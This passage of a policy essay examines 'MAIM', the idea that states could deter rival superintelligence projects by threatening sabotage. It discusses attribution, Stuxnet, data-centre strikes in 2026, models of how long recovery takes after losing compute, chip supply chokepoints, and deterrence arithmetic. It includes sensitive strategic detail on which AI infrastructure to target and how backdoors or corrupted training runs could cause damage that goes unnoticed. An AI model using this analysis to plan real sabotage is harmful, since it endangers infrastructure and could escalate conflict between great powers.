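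Baliga and colleagues find that a victim does better if it can commit in advance to a policy on retaliation. It should promise to retaliate more readily than it will later want to when the evidence is strong, and sometimes less readily when the evidence is ambiguous. For AI, that would mean firmly promising to retaliate for well-documented sabotage and showing considerable restraint over an unexplained training failure. They assume that a victim wants to retaliate once it knows the culprit, but a government facing a nuclear power may not. They also suggest that confusion could sometimes contain a conflict, since a state that cannot tell who attacked it may not strike back.

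### Small enough to hide

Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, because American sensors would track the attack and very few countries could mount it. Quieter attacks may be harder to trace, and threats of retaliation may do little to deter a saboteur who expects to stay hidden. But an attack small or subtle enough to conceal may also do less damage.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known attempt to get both. It made centrifuges malfunction over more than a year. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs inside the country. European security researchers eventually exposed the worm after it had spread to computers around the world. It did nothing on those computers because its creators designed it to cause damage only under conditions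 specific to Natanz. Baliga and colleagues attribute the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme to the United States and Israel.

This suggests that hidden sabotage can work for a long time. But the worm did not end Iran's nuclear programme, and in September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja still described American pre-emption of it as "ongoing". While the worm stayed hidden, it also gave Tehran no reason to reconsider, since a government that blames bad parts will order better ones. The secret got out because the worm spread, so a government that relies on anonymity has to plan for losing it. Mueller advises against clandestine attacks on a serious adversary unless the attacker is ready for exposure and escalation.

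A year of disruption might matter more to an AI project than it did to Iran. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a delay as long as Stuxnet's could have erased the American lead. It is harder to judge whether a saboteur could stay hidden inside a leading AI company for that long.

### Proving a weapon without losing it

The threatening state must also convince its rival that it can carry out the sabotage. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) note in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that nuclear powers could display their weapons openly because the other side had no effective countermeasure. A cyber capability usually depends on a flaw in the target's systems, and it may disappear if the target learns of the flaw and repairs it.

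In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a secret capability cannot deter anyone, but that claiming to have it without proof invites disbelief and demonstrating it helps the target fix the weakness. Claims without proof may still have some deterrent value, because Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* that, under some conditions, a defender can deter an attacker with signals the attacker cannot verify.

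In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that states do not always hide such capabilities. The choice depends mostly on whether the state has other ways to do the same thing and how quickly the adversary could respond. In the 1960s, the United States hid how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, because it had no substitute and expected the Soviets to adapt. A spy ring revealed the secret, and the Soviets moved their submarines closer to home and armed them with longer-range missiles. By the 1980s, the Americans had recovered much of the capability and talked about it openly, because they had concluded that the Soviets would have great trouble building quieter submarines even if they knew why they needed them.

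A state can also show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union see that the technology was real while feeding it misleading details. Harvard's Belfer Center has proposed that a state sacrifice one cyber capability to hint that it has others. That might suit MAIM, since lax security at AI laboratories probably gives a capable intelligence service more than one way to break in.

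The hint may not work for long. In the 2021 International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long warned that revealing a capability during a crisis may help for only a couple of years unless the state can lock in its gains. The adversary backs down, repairs its weaknesses and returns to the dispute. An AI developer could similarly pause a project, secure its systems and then resume.

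AI is also shortening the time that flaws stay hidden. A government may lose its means of sabotage, even if it reveals nothing, because the target's own AI tools find the weakness. By Green and Long's reasoning, a state loses least by advertising threats against weaknesses that the target already knows about and cannot quickly repair. Hendrycks and Khoja point to two such weaknesses: data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and fragile supply chains for the best chips.

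## Would destroying data centres or cutting chip supply stop the project?

An attacker could target the training run, the model weights, the installed chips and their power, or the supply of new chips. Some of these losses would delay a developer by days, and others could delay it by a year or more.

### What a strike can take away

During a training run, developers regularly save copies of the half-finished model. If an attacker cuts the power in the ninth week of a ten-week run, the developer loses the work since the last copy and the time it takes to restart. Unnoticed tampering is worse, because the saved copies may contain the damage and the developer has to work out which ones are clean. Delaney adds that if China planted a backdoor in an American model, or merely claimed to have, the United States might not trust the model with military work.

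An attacker would have almost no chance of destroying every copy of a model's weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and the owners can keep copies in several countries. But the weights are useless without chips to run them, and an intelligence recursion would need enough chips to run thousands of AIs doing research at once. A state that lost its chips after training a model could therefore do little with it.

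That makes hardware the most valuable target, and much of it is concentrated at a few sites. In November 2026 the largest site by power was the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 in Memphis was second, at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the site cost $35.8 billion and has the computing capacity of 1.1 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use it, so one strike would set back three companies. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

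Burying such a site would be difficult. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so an underground Colossus 2 would have to shed almost a gigawatt of it, and the cooling equipment would probably reveal the site's location. Reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are possible but expensive. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), they probably would not reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside. An attacker can also take a large cluster offline without reaching the chips, by wrecking the transformers, generators or cooling.

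### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* reports that the strikes disrupted apps and banking. Amazon confirmed structural damage and power cuts, and the fire suppression systems added water damage. The Intercept (2026) calls the strikes the first deliberate military attack on private data centres. According to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), such buildings are protected against intruders but not against drones and missiles.

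On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, and on 2 April Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to an article from Georgia Tech. Iran also declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets.

These attacks are good evidence that cheap weapons can damage a commercial data centre, but weaker evidence about MAIM. The Amazon sites provided cloud services, and the attacker was a nearby country that was already being bombed and had less to fear from escalation than China or the United States would in peacetime. Amazon also urged its customers to move their work to other regions, and an AI developer with chips elsewhere could move its work too.

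### How many sites would an attacker have to hit?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagine fewer important sites, in an economy that depends on "a few dozen" very large campuses.

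The number of chips an attacker would have to destroy depends on how many the project could use, as well as how many it uses now. Suppose a project uses a fifth of a country's AI chips. A government that believed its survival was at stake could move the project onto chips that normally run chatbots and office software. The attacker would then have to destroy more than four fifths of the country's AI chips before the project ran short.

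Moving a training run like this may mean spreading it across several sites. In distributed training, each site works on part of the job and exchanges updates with the others over long-distance cables. Leading companies have used versions of this method. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network joining its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Losing one of two linked campuses would not necessarily end the run, though linking such large sites does not hide them.

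A government that wanted to hide its data centres would have to build smaller ones. Epoch AI generally tracks data centres that will reach about 100 megawatts or more, and finds smaller ones harder to locate. Ten sites just under that size would together match the power of Colossus 2. They would train a model less efficiently if the links between them were slow, and the cables connecting them would also become targets. Still, a determined government could build ten sites, and if an attacker's intelligence service missed three of them, the attacker would overestimate the damage it had done.

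In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They would give American developers reserve capacity outside the United States, but a rival could attack the sites without striking American soil.

Cyberattacks could reach many sites at once. But Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that they have almost always had tactical rather than strategic effects, partly because attackers struggle to predict what their operations will do. AI agents may change that, but a government that threatens a cyberattack today is threatening a strategic effect that few cyberattacks have achieved.

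### How long would recovery take?

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose a country's installed compute grows g-fold a year, an attack destroys a fraction f of it, and new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. The country is back at its earlier level when deliveries since the attack equal what it lost, which takes

t = ln(1 + f) / ln(g)

years. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Borrowing that figure for g, losing half of all compute costs about 5 months and losing 90% costs about 8. Even losing everything costs only 9 months, the time in which compute would have doubled anyway.

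Rebuilding halls, transformers and grid connections would add to these times, perhaps a lot, because securing power for a new site can take years in some parts of the United States. But a government could give its most important project the first chips to arrive. Money would be a smaller obstacle. American technology companies are spending about $670 billion in one year on compute clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Colossus 2 cost about 5% of that.

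An attacker could strike again, but each recovery would be faster than the last as long as deliveries kept growing. If it destroyed the same amount of compute each time the country regained its old level, the second recovery would take under 4 months and the third under 3. Limiting a project this way would require bombing a great power several times a year.

Cutting the supply of chips changes the result. If only a fraction d of the planned deliveries arrives, the recovery time becomes

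t = ln(1 + f/d) / ln(g)

If chip deliveries fall to a quarter of their usual level, replacing half of the country's compute takes about 14 months instead of 5, and replacing 90% takes about 20 months. With no deliveries, the country can't replace the compute it lost.

The supply chain is concentrated. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on them. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees money and physical limits as the only constraints on the AI race. But cutting supply doesn't affect chips that are already running. A developer with enough of them to begin a recursion could carry on, so this threat works best early or together with an attack on installed chips.

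Cutting chip supply is also easier for Washington than for Beijing. The United States can restrict China's supply through export controls, without using force. To cut American supply, China would probably have to blockade or attack Taiwan, which would start a far larger crisis and deprive much of the world of chips, including China. Beijing's best defence is to make its own chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses the company's Ascend chips, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates the site's capacity at just 7% of Colossus 2's.

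### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear sites show how a government may respond once it has lost its equipment but kept its experts. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite serious inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

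In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Even though the craters were visible, the attackers could not agree on how much time they had gained. By February 2026 the two countries were at war with Iran again.

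An AI project might recover faster than these programmes did. Iraq and Iran had to obtain restricted equipment in secret, whereas an American developer can order more chips from its usual supplier. A Chinese developer under export controls is closer to Iran's position. Iraq's response is a warning for MAIM in particular, because a government that had been building AI in large, visible data centres might rebuild with more determination in small, hidden ones.

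### Attacking the leader or copying it

American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks what Washington and Beijing would do. The report's recommendations include better tracking of the inputs to AGI, diplomatic channels with China, and an exercise in which officials would decide when and how to block a Chinese AGI project.

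The press concentrated on bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes as saying that conventional munitions can destroy data centres and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But Stokes also calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* puts that passage first. He recommends holding an exercise, which would at least make officials work out which buildings they would have to hit.

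He also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China develops it first, which may be more practical. Delaney sees the same option for China. If China can keep stealing American weights well into a recursion, it may never fall far enough behind to need to attack.

Some models can be copied without theft because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of these open-weight models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A strike on a data centre cannot undo a model's publication. However, laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and a recursion might widen the gap quickly.

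Even if China stole the model that was running a recursion, it could run far fewer copies of it than the United States could. Horinger could run about one copy for every fourteen at Colossus 2, other things being equal. A laggard with few chips therefore has more reason to attack than one with enough chips to make full use of stolen weights.

### Would a delay deter anyone?

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three steps. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which he thinks is 70% likely. China must then respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). The chance of all three is about 25%.

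The numbers are Delaney's own judgments, but the six-month standard lets us check the second step against the recovery model. If chips kept arriving at the old rate and sites could be rebuilt quickly, China would have to destroy about 58% of American compute to cause a six-month delay, which would take a major military campaign. Corrupting a training run, or cutting chip deliveries as well, might cause the same delay with less destruction, so 60% for that step is not absurd, but it seems high for an attack on data centres alone.

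A short calculation shows when Rehman and his colleagues are right that a state might as well race and risk sabotage. Let W be the value of winning, b the chance that sabotage defeats the project, and K whatever a failed attempt costs beyond the lost prize. Racing is better than stopping if

(1 − b) × W > b × K

K includes the ruined hardware and perhaps a wider war. If K were zero, racing would be worthwhile unless sabotage were certain. When the prize W is 100 and the chance of sabotage b is 0.9, a K of about 11 is enough to deter. If b is only 0.5, K has to be as large as the prize. For a government that expects permanent dominance, the $35.8 billion it would lose with Colossus 2 is small compared with the prize. Unless sabotage is almost certain to work, most of the deterrence has to come from the danger of war, even though proponents of MAIM present it mainly as a threat to make projects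 fail.

Delay matters more when the race is close. Delaney argues that supremacy depends on the gap between the two sides, not on which country first crosses a fixed threshold of superintelligence. A leader only five or six months ahead could lose its whole advantage to one successful strike, and might decide that a sprint was not worth the risk. With a two-year lead, it could absorb the same strike and stay ahead.

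### Staying vulnerable or becoming resilient

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave their data centres exposed, because rivals most fear a project that nobody can stop. According to Delaney, governments that favoured MAIM would hold back from the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could monitor their projects and use hacking instead of bombs, while those that preferred to race would harden their sites, invest in distributed training and threaten severe retaliation.

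In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose resilience for a different purpose, which is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep long-term options open. They advise the United States to make its AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that AI gives its adversaries, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace.

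Mazarr reaches a similar position through the history of deterrence. In his view, deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, and MAIM reverses that logic. He proposes hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating AI infrastructure, and having the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's progress.

This is persuasive if AI advances gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, because neither side would then face a moment when it must strike or submit. He concedes that a single decisive threshold could change this. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about a fast recursion, resilience would protect the most dangerous project along with everything else, and dispersed sites would be harder to monitor.

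The transition would also be risky, because hardening takes years and a rival that saw it under way might conclude that it had to attack before the work was finished. Dispersing early, while no one believed a decisive lead was near, would probably cause less alarm than rushing to build bunkers during a crisis.
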